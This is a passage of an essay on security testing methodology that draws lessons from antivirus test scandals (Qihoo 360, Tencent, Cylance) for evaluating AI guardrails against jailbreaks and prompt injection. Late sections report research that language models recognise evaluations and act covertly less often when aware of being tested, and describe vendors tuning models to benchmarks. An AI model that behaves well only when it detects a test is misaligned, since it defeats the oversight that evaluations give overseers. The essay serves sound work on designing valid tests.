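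*You have to try hard to be less competent* (2007), a post on the vendor ESET's blog WeLiveSecurity, objected that one in three of the 18 samples was obviously not a virus and that 18 files were too few to judge any product. Each file in a set of 18 is worth 5.6 percentage points, so a product that ignored six harmless files would lose a third of its score. Virus Bulletin's *AV testing practices questioned* (2007) instead puts the set at 35 samples, some of them from the audience.

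Morris did have a grievance against some testing laboratories. He told Datamation that in an earlier test of his own, most products had caught fewer than half of the viruses and ClamAV had caught all but one. The laboratories then refused to test Untangle's product because it contained ClamAV, which they said had done poorly in their own tests. They would not show him the results or the samples, so he could not check whether their samples were any better than his.

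### Malware made for the test

A tester who creates new malware by modifying real malware cannot be sure that the result still works. The largest dispute over this practice concerned *Consumer Reports*, the American magazine that tests household products. In 2006 its publisher, Consumers Union, hired the laboratory Independent Security Evaluators to make 5,500 new variants from six categories of known viruses. Consumers Union then tried them on 12 antivirus products.

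Consumers Union used variants to test how well the products recognized viruses that the vendors had never analyzed. Evon Beckford of Consumers Union said in Datamation's *AV Vendors Flip Over CU's Dummy Viruses* that vendors cannot update their products instantly, so users depend on prediction in the meantime. He considered variants realistic because inexperienced virus writers mostly modify existing viruses. Peter Firstbrook, a Gartner analyst, called the vendors' complaints ridiculous because all their products did well on known viruses and the open question was how they handled new ones.

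Vendors and established testers first objected that creating viruses for tests was unsafe. Igor Muttik of McAfee warned that such viruses can leak and do damage. John Hawes of Virus Bulletin saw no need to take the risk, because criminals already supplied plenty of new viruses. Many antivirus companies also had rules against creating viruses, partly because the public often suspected them of writing the malware they sold protection against.

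Seltzer (2006), in *Ethics and Virus Testing*, thought this was an overreaction. He knew of no notorious case of test malware escaping. He also pointed out that the security industry honored researchers who published working attacks on software flaws, even though such work had hurt far more bystanders than malware research had.

The doubts about validity were harder to answer. In *AV Testing SANS virus creation*, Harley (2006) wrote to the SANS Institute, a security training organization whose research director had called the method fair and rigorous. A remark by Beckford made Harley suspect that the laboratory had used virus generators, which assemble viruses automatically and often produce ones that do not work. Consumers Union had published only an outline of its method, so outsiders could not tell whether the 5,500 files were working viruses. If they were not, the products with the highest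 scores would have been the ones with the most false positives. Harley claimed only that this could not be ruled out.

In his letter of 2000, Wells had described a dilemma for testers who create viruses. To prove that the viruses work, a tester has to give them to another laboratory, which makes the tester a virus distributor. If the tester keeps them private, no one else can confirm the results. The dilemma is less severe than it sounds, because antivirus laboratories routinely exchange dangerous files and could have checked a sample of the 5,500 under the usual precautions.

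Wells and Harley preferred a retrospective test. The tester installs the products, stops them from updating, waits a month or two, and then tries them on malware that has appeared since. The samples are new to the products but come from real attackers, not from the tester. Wells had designed such a test for the magazine *PC World* in 2000. Seltzer had run one for *PC Magazine* and found that he had not waited long enough to collect many samples. Waiting longer produces more samples, but the test then measures an older version of the product. A variant created by the tester can be used on the current version immediately, provided the tester has shown that the variant works.

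The same issue of *Consumer Reports* judged anti-spyware products with Spycar, a set of harmless programs that imitate what spyware does. *Vendors Cry Foul Over Anti-Spyware Tests* (Patrizio, 2006) reported that the vendors of those products were just as unhappy.

### Cylance's samples

Ten years later the vendor Cylance gave prospective customers malware samples so they could compare its product with others themselves. Cylance used machine learning to judge files and complained that independent tests favored older vendors. In the fall of 2016 a software engineer tried 48 of its samples. Cylance's product flagged all of them and competing products flagged fewer, so the engineer examined nine files more closely. Only two of the nine contained malware, according to SecurityWeek's *Cylance Battles Malware Testing Industry*, which relies on an investigation by the news site Ars Technica.

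On those figures, a competitor that caught all 41 real samples and ignored the other seven would have scored 85 percent, compared with 100 percent for Cylance. SecurityWeek put Cylance's false positive rate at just over 14.5 percent, which is seven divided by all 48 samples. The rate is usually calculated as the share of harmless files that are flagged, which for Cylance was 100 percent. But these seven files were too few and too unusual to show how the product would have treated ordinary software.

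Cylance's *The Truth on Broken Samples* (2017) called the bad files an accident. The company had been using a malware-sharing site to download files that at least ten antivirus products flagged. Because vendors using the site already knew these files by their hashes, Cylance ran them through packers, which compress or encrypt a program so that its bytes change but it should still run. Criminals do the same to evade detection. Some of the files were already packed, and packing them again could stop them from running. Cylance had built the system for its own research and later began sharing the output with customers. It says it has since switched to starting with malware known to work and testing each altered copy before sharing it.

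The engineer suspected that Cylance was supplying bogus malware that only its own product would catch. The bad files were consistent with both that suspicion and Cylance's explanation. A vendor whose product flags every broken sample gets a perfect score in its own trials, so it has little reason to look for errors. This is a good reason not to use samples from one of the vendors being tested, whatever its motives. Vikram Phatak, the head of the testing company NSS Labs, defended the idea of altering known malware and criticized only how Cylance had done it.

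Chad Skipper, Cylance's head of product testing, went further in SC Media's *Cylance denies providing fake malware samples*. He argued that a broken file still has the "earmarks of malware" and that attackers produce such files too. Unlike blocking a payroll program, blocking a broken virus does the user no harm. But letting it through does no harm either, so a competitor that ignored it deserved no penalty. Under AMTSO's principles, which Harley reprints, testers should classify test cases as malicious, innocent or invalid. A broken sample is invalid, so the tester should leave it out of both the detection rate and the false positive count. Cylance conceded much the same in its own account, writing that a sample that does not run cannot be used to measure effectiveness.

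### How junk became malware

Tests with invalid samples also changed the products. In the 1990s many reviewers took their samples from virus exchange sites. Harley's 2006 letter says these collections contained not only viruses but also random text files, scraps of source code, corrupted viruses, and "intendeds", programs meant to be viruses that could not replicate. A vendor that ignored such files scored lower than one that flagged them, and customers read the reviews, so some vendors added detection for files they knew were harmless. Harley finds this understandable but objects that it made poor tests look legitimate.

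It also made an easy way of checking samples unreliable. A tester who accepts a file because many products flag it will accept junk that vendors flag only to avoid losing points. Cylance's rule of ten detections had this weakness even before the packing began. Harley suggests that vendors who insist on detecting test objects should label them as such, the way some products report the EICAR file as "not a virus".

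The more reliable check is to run each sample on an unprotected machine and see what it does. Even this can mislead, because some malware stays inactive when it detects that it is running in a virtual machine, a simulated computer that laboratories commonly use. A sample that does nothing in the laboratory may be broken, or it may be malware that would work on a real computer.

### Validity rules for AI test cases

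AI testers routinely write or rewrite their own attacks, which antivirus testers were long reluctant to do. A leaked jailbreak prompt matters less than a leaked virus because it cannot spread by itself. Planted instructions that one agent passes on to another are riskier, and AMTSO's June draft on agentic security products tells testers to use fake credentials and servers they control. As with the *Consumer Reports* variants, a newly written attack may not work at all.

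Under the draft's main rule, a test case normally counts only if the harm can occur in the same environment when the security product is absent, disabled or set not to intervene. If the attack fails even then, the tester should not record a missed detection. The tester also has to separate what the product did from what the model would have done without it.

Suppose a tester plants 100 malicious instructions for an agent protected by a guardrail, and six succeed. The tester then switches the guardrail off and finds that the model refuses or ignores 40 of the instructions. Only the other 60 are valid for this setup. If the six successes are among them, the guardrail stopped 54 out of 60, or 90 percent, rather than the 94 percent calculated from all 100. The error is larger for a useless guardrail, which would appear to stop 40 percent of the attacks while actually stopping none.

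If the guardrail removes an instruction before the model reads it, a test of the protected agent alone can't show whether the model would have refused the instruction anyway. Running the same attack without the guardrail, as a baseline, shows this. A refusal counts in the product's favor only if the product demonstrably caused it. The baseline should also include harmless tasks, to catch attacks that fail only because the agent is broken. If the agent's email tool doesn't work, every attempt to steal data by email will fail, and so will every ordinary request to send a message.

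Test cases can also stop working between runs. The server meant to receive the stolen data may go offline, a tool may no longer connect to the agent, or the company behind the model may update it. The draft calls such cases inactive, by analogy with inactive malware. A case remains valid if the tester can safely imitate the missing part, for example by running a substitute server, and confirm that the harm would have occurred. AMTSO recommends running the baseline before and after the protected test where possible. Without the second baseline, a tester might credit a guardrail with an improvement that came from a model update during testing.

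Models respond partly at random, so one baseline run is not enough. If an attack succeeds in only three out of ten runs without a guardrail, a single failure with the guardrail on is almost no evidence that the guardrail stopped it. The tester needs to compare success rates over many runs with and without the guardrail.

If an attack fails the baseline, the draft lets testers reuse it as a harmless control. This seems a mistake when the text is plainly malicious. An email that tells an agent to forward its owner's passwords is still an attack even if the tested model ignores it, and few users would mind if a guardrail removed it. Like Cylance's broken files, it belongs in neither the attack count nor the harmless count.

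A tester examining a model's own resistance cannot apply the rule directly, because there is no separate product to switch off. The closest substitute is to show that the attack gets a harmful answer from another model. The combinations that FAR.AI found to be universal against Grok 4.5 meet this test, so their weaker results against Claude Fable 5 are evidence about that model, not a sign of badly built attacks. If a combination fails on every model, nobody can tell from the scores whether the defenses were good or the attack was defective. Defective jailbreaks make every model look safer, unlike defective malware samples, which make careful antivirus products look worse. A model can also pass because it is not capable enough to follow the attack, for example because it cannot decode the cipher that hides the request.

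### Judging whether an attack succeeded

A tester can often check directly whether an attack on an agent succeeded. AMTSO's draft gives more weight to observable evidence, such as records of the agent's actions or data arriving at the tester's server, than to a vendor's claim that its product intervened. If the agent flags an email as suspicious but then follows its instructions, the attack has succeeded. When the evidence is contradictory or the recording was inadequate, the tester should mark the case as inconclusive rather than guess.

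A jailbreak usually produces only text, and a person or another AI model has to decide whether that text is harmful. The crudest method is to count every answer that is not a refusal as a successful attack. This can overcount, because a model may agree to explain how to make a poison and then give only generalities or invented chemistry. Such answers are more likely when the attack uses a cipher or a rare language, in which the model may make more mistakes. The method can also miss real attacks, because a model may open with a refusal and then supply the instructions as part of a story.

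Whether to measure the model's compliance or the answer's usefulness to an attacker depends on the purpose of the test. A developer who wants to know whether the model follows its rules can count any compliance with a forbidden request as a failure. Someone estimating the danger to the public needs to know whether the answer would help an attacker. The judge must then understand the subject, because no responsible tester will try out a chemical weapon recipe to see whether it works. A test can ask the judge for both labels and report them separately.

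Judges' mistakes distort scores differently depending on the model under test. FAR.AI's automated judge missed 23.6 percent of successful jailbreaks and counted 2.3 percent of failed ones as successes. If those error rates held for every model and every kind of attack, and nobody corrected for them, they would have the following effect.

| True attack success rate | Rate the judge would report | Share of reported successes that are false |
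|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3% | 75% |
| 10% | 10% | 21% |
| 50% | 39% | 3% |
| 75% | 58% | 1% |

The judge's errors make a very resistant model look worse than it is and a vulnerable one look better, which narrows the gap between them. When 1 percent of attacks truly succeed, three out of four successes the judge reports are mistakes. If the true rate were 75 percent, FAR.AI's threshold for a universal jailbreak, the uncorrected score would fall well below it.

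A tester who knows both of the judge's error rates can correct the distortion on average. With these figures, the tester subtracts 0.023 from the reported rate and divides the result by 0.741. The divisor is the share of real successes that the judge catches minus the share of failures that it miscounts as successes.

The correction works only if the judge's error rates on the answers being scored match its rates on the answers that people labeled to check it, and the 2025 MLCommons test shows that they may not. Its judge wrongly flagged 29.7 percent of the acceptable answers in the labeled set. At that rate, it could never report more than about 70 percent of answers as acceptable, yet it reported about 80 percent for the undisguised prompts, so it must have wrongly flagged a smaller share of those answers. If it wrongly flags acceptable answers more often when prompts are disguised, part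 of the 20-point drop that MLCommons measured came from the judge and not from the models.

Testers can guard against this by having people label a random sample of answers for each model and each family of attacks, with and without the disguise. For a highly resistant model, they can read every reported success, since there will be few and most may be false. Human labels are also imperfect. FAR.AI's experts disagreed over chemistry and explosives, for example. At least two people should label each answer independently, and the tester should publish how often they agreed. If qualified people cannot agree that an answer is harmful, the request is a poor test case, and the tester should rewrite or drop it before ranking any models.

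## Testing the same version that users receive

Even well-chosen attacks that work produce a misleading score if the tested product differs from the one customers use. In spring 2015, three leading antivirus laboratories penalized one vendor for submitting a product that differed from its public version, and another for tuning its public version to a test.

### Qihoo 360

Qihoo 360, a Chinese company that gave away its security software, had more than 509 million monthly PC users at the end of 2014. According to Tom's Guide's *'Cheating' Chinese Antivirus Firm Blames Cultural Differences*, its products ranked in the middle of independent tests until 2015, when one tied for first place with Bitdefender and Kaspersky in an AV-TEST round.

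On April 20, 2015, an anonymous writer published an article on a platform run by Qihoo's competitor Baidu, accusing Qihoo of cheating. *Qihoo 360 says to quit test amid AV-C's cheating accusations* (He Yini, 2015) quotes sources who said the article led AV-Comparatives to investigate. AV-TEST and Virus Bulletin joined the investigation, and on April 30 the three laboratories published a joint statement, *AV-Comparatives, AV-TEST and Virus Bulletin comment on allegations of inappropriate behavior*.

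Qihoo's product contained four engines, the components that decide whether a file is malicious. One came from the Romanian vendor Bitdefender, and another, QVM, was Qihoo's own. In every product that Qihoo had submitted for testing, the Bitdefender engine was on by default and QVM was off. As far as the laboratories could determine, these two defaults were reversed in the versions generally available in Qihoo's main markets. The laboratories concluded from their test data that users were getting considerably less protection, and probably more false positives, than the submitted versions would have given them. Users could change these settings, but most people never do, which is why most tests use the defaults.

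The laboratories compared the submitted products with the public ones and then questioned Qihoo. The company first confirmed some smaller changes. It had turned on detection of cracked software and of programs that generate license keys, and it had directed cloud lookups to servers closer to the laboratories. It did not confirm that the engines also differed until the laboratories had asked about them several times. The laboratories revoked all certifications and rankings Qihoo's products had received that year.

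Computerworld's *Antivirus test labs call Chinese security company cheat* reported that the testers got the software directly from Qihoo because the public version was not widely available outside China. But Qihoo had also posted copies with the test settings on seemingly public parts of its websites, so even a download from there could have been the wrong version. To get the version that users receive, a tester has to follow the same links as an ordinary customer in the vendor's main market.

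Qihoo replied in *Qihoo and testing labs multiple engine technology explained* that it had declared the configuration when submitting the product and that the laboratories had confirmed it. It kept the outside engine off in the public version because most of its users had less powerful computers, and it ignored that constraint "to satisfy lab conditions". It added on Facebook that the tests reflected Western users' habits and that all Chinese vendors modified their products for foreign laboratories.

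The argument about weak computers may justify the public settings, but it is also a reason to test them, because people with weak computers had those settings. Qihoo also wrote that nobody had alleged that users got less protection than the tests showed, but the joint statement had alleged this. The two sides gave contradictory accounts of what Qihoo declared. If the laboratories had published each product's settings before the test, the two sides would have had little to argue about.

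It is less clear how much the choice of engine mattered in 2015. AV-TEST's *Qihoo 360*, a page of past results, shows that a product labeled "QVM" earned 5.5 of 6 points for protection in December 2014. That suggests QVM was good, unless Qihoo had already switched it off in the products it submitted. In October 2017 AV-TEST tested a later Qihoo product in two configurations. It scored 1 point for protection with its default engine and 4 with the Avira and Bitdefender engines, and only the second configuration was certified. The 2017 result doesn't establish how large the gap was in 2015, but it shows that the engine setting alone can determine whether a product passes.

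On May 4, 2015, Qihoo announced that it would leave AV-Comparatives' tests, calling their standards out of date in the age of cloud security. The South China Morning Post's *Qihoo cuts ties with three antivirus testing firms in software dispute* reported that Qihoo was leaving all three laboratories. By August, AV-TEST was again publishing results for a Qihoo product, this time labeled "BD+QVM".

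### Tencent

When the laboratories questioned Qihoo, it accused Baidu and another Chinese vendor, Tencent, of similar conduct. The laboratories found flags carrying the names of test laboratories in both companies' products, and similar flags in Qihoo's. They found no evidence that the flags gave Baidu or Tencent a significant advantage, and they accepted the two companies' explanations.

Within days, however, AV-TEST also caught Tencent cheating in the test that measures how much a product slows a computer down. Tencent's score had improved sharply from one month to the next. Andreas Marx, the head of AV-TEST, explained in iTnews' *Security vendor Tencent found cheating in tests* that Tencent's scanner skipped all the programs used in the test, which it identified by file names such as AcroRd32.exe, the name of Acrobat Reader. When AV-TEST renamed the programs, Tencent's performance dropped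 significantly.

An antivirus product can legitimately skip a file it has already checked by recording the file's hash and rescanning only if the hash changes. Tencent's product instead skipped files whose names were on a list, so malware could escape scanning by using the name of a listed program. The list included some little-used programs from AV-TEST's benchmark and grew each month to match the next round, which ordinary optimization would not explain. The three laboratories revoked the affected awards that Tencent had received in 2015.

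Unlike Qihoo's test settings, the list was in all recent public versions of Tencent's products, so a tester who bought a copy in a shop would have measured the same inflated speed. John Hawes of Virus Bulletin told The Register that it was hard to keep anything about the test secret because Tencent's software sent so much data back to the company.

A reader who signed as "drsolly" blamed the testers in the comments on *Another anti-virus vendor caught cheating in independent tests* (Cluley, 2015). The reader argued that randomizing the file names would have taken a few seconds, and that a sound test should assume vendors will try to exploit it. Another reader answered that Tencent had agreed to the test's rules and then tried to get around them. Both had a point. Random names would have defeated this list, but not one that identified the same programs by their hashes.

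### Builds, settings and recognition

A vendor can submit a special build, whose code differs from that of the public version. It can submit the public program with special settings, as the laboratories found Qihoo had done. It can also give everyone the same program but design it to recognize a test and behave differently there, as Tencent did. A tester can detect a special build by comparing its files with those of a public copy, and special settings by comparing the configuration with that of a fresh installation. Neither comparison reveals a program that recognizes tests. To detect one, the tester has to change the cues the program might use, as AV-TEST did when it changed the file names.

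Special builds and settings are sometimes reasonable. Version 1.4 of Virus Bulletin's VB100 rules let a vendor supply a build that fixed a bug affecting only the test environment, or change the detection engine's sensitivity. Virus Bulletin could refuse such requests and promised to report any change that might affect the results. Under Virus Bulletin's 2026 test plan, vendors get at least ten days' notice of a test, may send new builds and configuration instructions, and can inspect the setup. These steps prevent later complaints that the tester installed the product badly. They also let vendors submit an unusual build or configuration, so testers need to publish what changed.

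Products that recognize tests go back at least to 1997, when McAfee accused its competitor Dr Solomon's of building a "cheat mode" into its scanner. After finding eleven different infections, the scanner switched to heuristic detection, which looks for suspicious characteristics and can catch unknown viruses. McAfee knew of no real user with so many different infections and concluded that the feature existed to impress reviewers. Dr Solomon's replied that a heavily infected computer needed closer scanning and that any user could turn the feature on. Jakub Kaminski agreed in Virus Bulletin that the feature was more useful in reviews than to users, but he thought it silly to condemn a method that detected more viruses.

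The feature still made test results misleading, because a reviewer scanning a large collection would have got a stronger detection mode than a user with one unknown virus. In 2015 Vesselin Bontchev, the researcher who had criticized the WildList, recalled the episode somewhat differently in a comment on Cluley's *Anti-virus product caught cheating by independent testing agency*. He remembered that the threshold was five viruses and that the feature was meant to keep the scanner fast when reviewers wrongly timed it on infected machines. He pointed out that a less scrupulous vendor could make its scanner flag every file once it detected a test. He suggested mixing clean files into the virus collection so that such a scanner would lose points for false positives.

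### Llama 4 and private variants

The AI case most like Qihoo's involved a chatbot ranking rather than a security test. On the website LMArena, people compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4 Maverick and advertised an LMArena score of 1417, which put it second to Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. But the score belonged to an "experimental chat version" that Meta had not released. Meta's announcement used those words, though the software developer Simon Willison writes in *Initial impressions of Llama 4* that he missed them at first.

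In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that it had customized the model to appeal to human voters. LMArena also released more than 2,000 of the comparisons, tightened its rules and added the public version to the ranking. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reports that in these comparisons the experimental version gave longer, more heavily formatted answers with many emoticons. The public version came 32nd, according to a social media post quoted in Tech Edition's *Meta's plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, later said in an interview quoted by Willison that it had been "relatively easy" to tune a version that could rank near the top, and that the released model had no such tuning.

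This was a special build, and Meta disclosed it so obscurely that many readers missed it. The public model's lower rank does not prove that it was less capable, because voters may have preferred the special build's style. In a security test, a vendor could similarly submit a version trained to refuse far more requests than the vendor would risk refusing in its product. That version could get an excellent jailbreak score without benefiting any customer.

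Vendors can also test many versions and publish only the best result. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), an audit of the same ranking, found that vendors could enter several private variants at once without having to release them or reveal whose they were. Meta tested 27 variants on the main ranking in the month before Llama 4 came out, and another 16 on the ranking for images. Google had ten on the main ranking.

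Choosing the best of many results inflates a score even if all the variants are equally good. Suppose a vendor enters 27 variants in a jailbreak test, and attacks succeed against each of them 10 percent of the time. If the tester makes 400 independent attempts on each variant, chance will typically move a measured rate by about 1.5 percentage points. The lowest of the 27 rates will on average be about 3 points, or twice that amount, below the true rate, so the vendor could advertise roughly 7 percent. A tester can limit this by publishing how many variants a vendor entered and by testing the chosen one again, scoring it only on the new attempts.

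### Models that recognize an evaluation

Dr Solomon's and Tencent's products could recognize a test only because programmers had written rules for doing so. A language model can recognize one without such rules, because the text it reads often contains signs of a test. For example, an inbox with only three emails, one of which asks for a password, does not look real. In the 2025 paper *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham and colleagues asked models to tell transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83, compared with 0.92 for people.

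A model can behave differently when it recognizes that it is being tested. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, a 2025 paper by researchers at OpenAI and Apollo Research, measured how often models acted covertly, for example by withholding information they should have reported. A new kind of training cut the rate for OpenAI's o3 from 13 percent to 0.4 percent. However, the models' written reasoning often mentioned that they were probably being evaluated, and the researchers found causal evidence that this awareness reduced covert behavior. They therefore could not rule out that it explained part of the improvement. In the same year, Anthropic suppressed internal signals in Claude Sonnet 4.5 that were linked to recognizing artificial situations, and in some cases the model misbehaved more often.

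These experiments measured how models from 2025 behaved without an attacker, so they do not show how far off a jailbreak or prompt injection score might be. To find out, a tester could adapt AV-TEST's renaming experiment by running the same attacks twice, once with obvious signs of a test and once with realistic names, files and messages. If the attacks succeed more often in the realistic setting, the artificial test overstates the model's security.

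The June 2026 draft of AMTSO's guidance on agentic security products recommends realistic settings for a different reason, to make the results relevant to users. A test of a coding agent, for example, should include repository files, build scripts and placeholder passwords. But the draft also requires invented data and fake credentials for safety, and these can reveal to the agent that it is being tested. Fake passwords should at least look real, and they should not be stored in a file called "test_secrets".

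### Default and hardened settings

Even an honest and fully disclosed change of setup can change a score greatly. Suppose 20 percent of attacks succeed against an agent that can make payments on its own, but only 5 percent succeed when the user has to approve each payment. A reader who saw only one figure would misjudge how secure the other setup is.

A security tester has to choose between a product's default settings and hardened ones, which the vendor or an expert has made stricter. Default settings are the better basis for comparing consumer products because most customers use them. Testing them also gives vendors a reason to ship safe defaults. A vendor that could choose its own test settings would be tempted to pick ones its customers would find too slow or restrictive.

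Large organizations often have staff who configure security products, so they may get much better results than the default settings would give. Similarly, an AI model that developers reach through an API may have no filter by default, because the vendor expects developers to add their own. Testing only the bare model would be a poor way to judge a carefully built application.

The best solution is to test both the default and hardened settings and publish the results separately, as AV-TEST did with Qihoo's engines in 2017. The main ranking should use the defaults. Any customer should be able to reproduce the hardened settings from published instructions. The tester should report false positives and delays for both configurations, because a vendor could otherwise improve its hardened score by blocking more of everything.

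### A procedure for testers

For an AI system, a tester could proceed as follows:

1. Buy access the way an ordinary customer would, and don't use an account, model name or web address that the vendor has set up for the test. If the vendor must provide access, for instance because the model is not yet public, label the result as a test of a prerelease version.
2. Before the first attack, record the exact model version, if the vendor reveals it, along with the system prompt, the safety settings and any guardrails. Also record the sampling settings, which control how random the answers are. For an agent, AMTSO's draft adds the software that runs it, its tools and their permissions, and the data and outside services it can reach.
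3. Save every input and output with the date, the type of account and the region. Mix the order of the attacks, so that an update halfway through does not affect only one category.
4. Ask the vendor to check the setup for mistakes. Publish every change it requests and, where possible, the results with and without that change.
5. Some weeks later, repeat a random part of the test on the public service, including some harmless requests. Use a new account and the same settings.
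6. Publish both sets of results, even if they agree.

The repeat test has to include enough attempts to detect a meaningful change. If attacks succeed in 20 of 200 attempts in the first round and 32 of 200 in the second, the success rate has risen from 10 to 16 percent, but the difference could still be due to chance. Running the subset twice during the original test shows how much the results vary when nothing has changed.

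Testing a hosted model through an ordinary account protects less against special treatment than testing a copy of a program bought in a shop. The vendor receives every prompt and could recognize the tester by the account, the payment details or a sudden stream of attacks. Testers can make this harder by using a second account that the vendor cannot connect to them and by spreading their attempts over time. These steps don't show whether the vendor trained the model on public attack lists, because customers would get the same model.

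### Silent updates

The procedure also has to deal with vendors that change a hosted model without telling anyone. A vendor can replace the model without changing its name, or change only the system prompt or a filter. Some vendors offer dated versions that are meant to stay fixed, but the filters applied to them can still change. If the second round of a test gives different results, the tester often can't tell which part the vendor changed, or whether it made the change because of the test.

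Antivirus products change constantly too. Before each VB100 test, Virus Bulletin lets the product download its latest updates, since users would have them. It tests again, normally every three months, to account for later changes. Under version 1.4 of the rules, a product lost its certification if its last pass was 180 days old.

AI testers could put a similar time limit on their results and repeat the test sooner if the vendor announces a new version. They can also compare new outputs with those recorded in the first round, because a sudden change in how a model refuses requests can reveal an update before they have enough data to measure its effect. A tester who wants to compare a model's security over a year needs a fixed version, but a test for buyers choosing a service today should use the current public version. The report should give the test dates next to the score.

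## Using held-out attacks to detect tuning to the test

A vendor that submits its ordinary public product may still have built that product around the test. If the vendor has the list of attacks, it can add a detection for each one, or train a model to refuse each one, and its score will rise even if its users are no safer. Testers look for this by comparing the score on the known list with the score on a held-out set of test cases the vendor has never seen. A large drop is suspicious, but it can have other causes, which the best-known results for AI guardrails do not rule out.

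### Learning from a test and tuning to it

Vendors are supposed to improve after a bad result. *Anti-malware testing undercover* (Corrons and Zwienenberg, 2016) describes an example in which a researcher found that malware in certain malformed emails could get past antivirus products. The researcher and a tester told every vendor about the problem and the coming test, and gave them time to fix it. The vendors knew what the test would contain, but users still benefited because the fixes closed a security hole before criminals had used it.

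The same paper describes a less useful way for vendors to respond to tests based on Metasploit, a toolkit of ready-made attacks on software flaws. A vendor can easily write simple detections for the toolkit's default attacks. Its product will then score excellently against those attacks but fail badly against others. These detections still have some value, since unskilled criminals use Metasploit too.

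Learning and tuning differ by degree, depending on how far the improvement extends beyond the test cases. If a product's detection rate rises by 30 points on published attacks and 25 points on comparable unseen ones, most of the improvement is general. If the rate on unseen attacks rises by only 2 points, the vendor has mostly tuned the product to the published attacks.

A high score on a known list doesn't show whether a product was tuned to the test. Virus Bulletin's *VB100 comparative review on Windows 7 Pro* (2013) describes a round of tests in which the magazine fixed its samples on June 26 and began certification in mid-July with the products' latest updates. Vendors therefore had "ample time" to cover every virus on the WildList, so a perfect result was the least a buyer could expect. AI testers now also see scores bunched near the top. Amin Karbasi, Cisco's chief AI scientist, suggests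 in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* that if everyone scores 95 percent on a benchmark, companies may be training on it. The benchmark may also have become too easy.

### Copied detections

Antivirus vendors could tune to a test without seeing its samples by copying their competitors' verdicts. This could raise a vendor's score because many testers counted files they hadn't checked as malware if several products flagged them. Marx and Dessmann noted in 2007 that quite a few vendors added detection for files without analyzing them if enough competitors already flagged them.

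Kaspersky's *On the way to better testing* describes two experiments in which false detections spread from Kaspersky to other vendors. In the first, a German computer magazine created a harmless file and asked Kaspersky to add a false detection for it. The magazine then uploaded the file to VirusTotal, a website that scans files with many antivirus products and shares the results with vendors. Some months later, more than 20 scanners flagged it. In the second, in early 2010, Kaspersky created 20 harmless files, added false detections for ten of them, and uploaded all 20 to VirusTotal several times. Within ten days, up to 14 other vendors were flagging the ten files.

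Competitors disputed how much this proved. ESET's *Kaspersky Virus Total and unacceptable shortcuts* (2010) points out that several vendors had flagged only one or two of the files. One had flagged them all, but only as "suspicious" and only in its online scanner. Kaspersky conceded that some products may also have flagged files independently because the files had general features that resembled malware. Results for the ten files Kaspersky had not falsely flagged could have shown how often that happened, but its account does not include them.

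Still, few people in the industry denied that copying happened. Panda Security's *Automated false positives* calls it an industry-wide problem that affected Kaspersky too, as Kaspersky had admitted. The head of Dr.Web, Kaspersky's main Russian competitor, told Krebs on Security (2015) that both companies had run experiments to expose vendors who copied blindly. By then the subject was more contentious, because former Kaspersky employees had anonymously told Reuters that the company deliberately tricked competitors into flagging good files, which Kaspersky denied.

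Kaspersky blamed magazines for ordering cheap tests with a million unchecked files, while ESET blamed testers for not checking them. With better checking, vendors no longer gain by flagging harmless files, but they can still raise their scores by copying competitors' correct verdicts, without getting better at recognizing new malware. To measure that ability, a tester needs malware that no competitor had flagged when the vendor last updated its product.

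### Freezing the product

The retrospective test that Wells and Harley preferred does this by trying a frozen product on later malware. In February 2010 AV-Comparatives ran an ordinary test and a retrospective one on the same 20 products. *File Detection Test February 2010* (2010) used about 1.2 million samples, mostly malware that had circulated in the previous eight months, and 15 of the 20 products detected more than 96 percent. *Retrospective / Proactive Test May 2010* (2010) froze the products on February 10 and tested them on 27,271 samples that appeared between February 11 and 18. Detection rates ranged from 11 to 63 percent.

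| Product | Known malware | Malware from the following week |
|---|---|---|
| G DATA | 99.6% | 61% |
| Panda | 99.2% | 63% |
| McAfee | 98.9% | 38% |
| PC Tools | 98.7% | 17% |
| Kaspersky | 97.1% | 59% |
| Microsoft | 96.3% | 59% |

PC Tools scored about 2 points higher than Microsoft on known malware but 42 points lower on new malware. Anyone choosing between them based only on the known-malware test would have missed the larger difference.

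The retrospective test measured how well a product recognized malware before its vendor had analyzed it. A low score doesn't prove tuning, because a vendor may honestly rely on fast updates or on another layer of protection. PC Tools seems to have done the latter. The 2010 test only scanned files, but in 2012 AV-Comparatives also ran the samples the scan had missed, to see whether products would stop them by their behavior. With that layer included, PC Tools' score rose from 53 to 82 percent.

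The size of the drop also depends on the test's design. In AV-Comparatives' *Retrospective / Proactive Test 2012*, products detected 47 to 95 percent of new samples by scanning alone, far more than in 2010. AV-Comparatives attributed the higher rates to collecting samples for about one day instead of a week and using only one sample per variant. The samples also weren't equally new to every vendor. In 2010, the laboratory consulted vendors' data and found that some vendors had seen certain files months or even years before others.

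Vendors objected that a frozen product lacked the updates and cloud lookups its customers had. AV-Comparatives called the complaint about the cloud a "marketing excuse". It replied that many companies disable the cloud connection, that cloud services mostly recognize known malware, and that some cloud-dependent products still missed many of the samples months later. But its own figures partly support the vendors. In the February 2010 test of known malware, Panda detected 99.2 percent with an internet connection and 73.3 percent without one, and Trend Micro's rate fell from 90.7 to 68.5 percent. The cloud probably helps less with new malware, but a test run without it cannot measure the difference.

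In guidance adopted in 2009, the standards body AMTSO accepted that testers cannot freeze a product that depends on the vendor's servers (*Best Practices for Testing in-the-Cloud Security Products*, 2016). It recommended testing live products on the freshest samples available and checking afterward which samples were valid. Testers should expose all products to a sample at nearly the same time, because a vendor whose product is tested later has longer to add a detection. Such a test reflects the vendor's speed of response, which a retrospective test deliberately leaves out.

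AV-Comparatives made its retrospective test optional and ran it only if enough vendors signed up. Vendors had little reason to pay for a test that might lower a product's score from 99 percent to 17 percent. The number of products fell from 20 in 2010 to 13 in the *Retrospective / Proactive Test 2014* (2014), and the last test listed on AV-Comparatives' *Heuristic / Behavioural Tests* page dates from 2015.

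A retrospective test is easier to run on an AI guardrail that anyone can download, because the guardrail works without updates or a cloud service. A tester can save a dated copy and try it on jailbreaks published afterward. If a model runs on the vendor's servers, the tester has to trust that a dated version has not changed.

### Ten guardrails on new prompts

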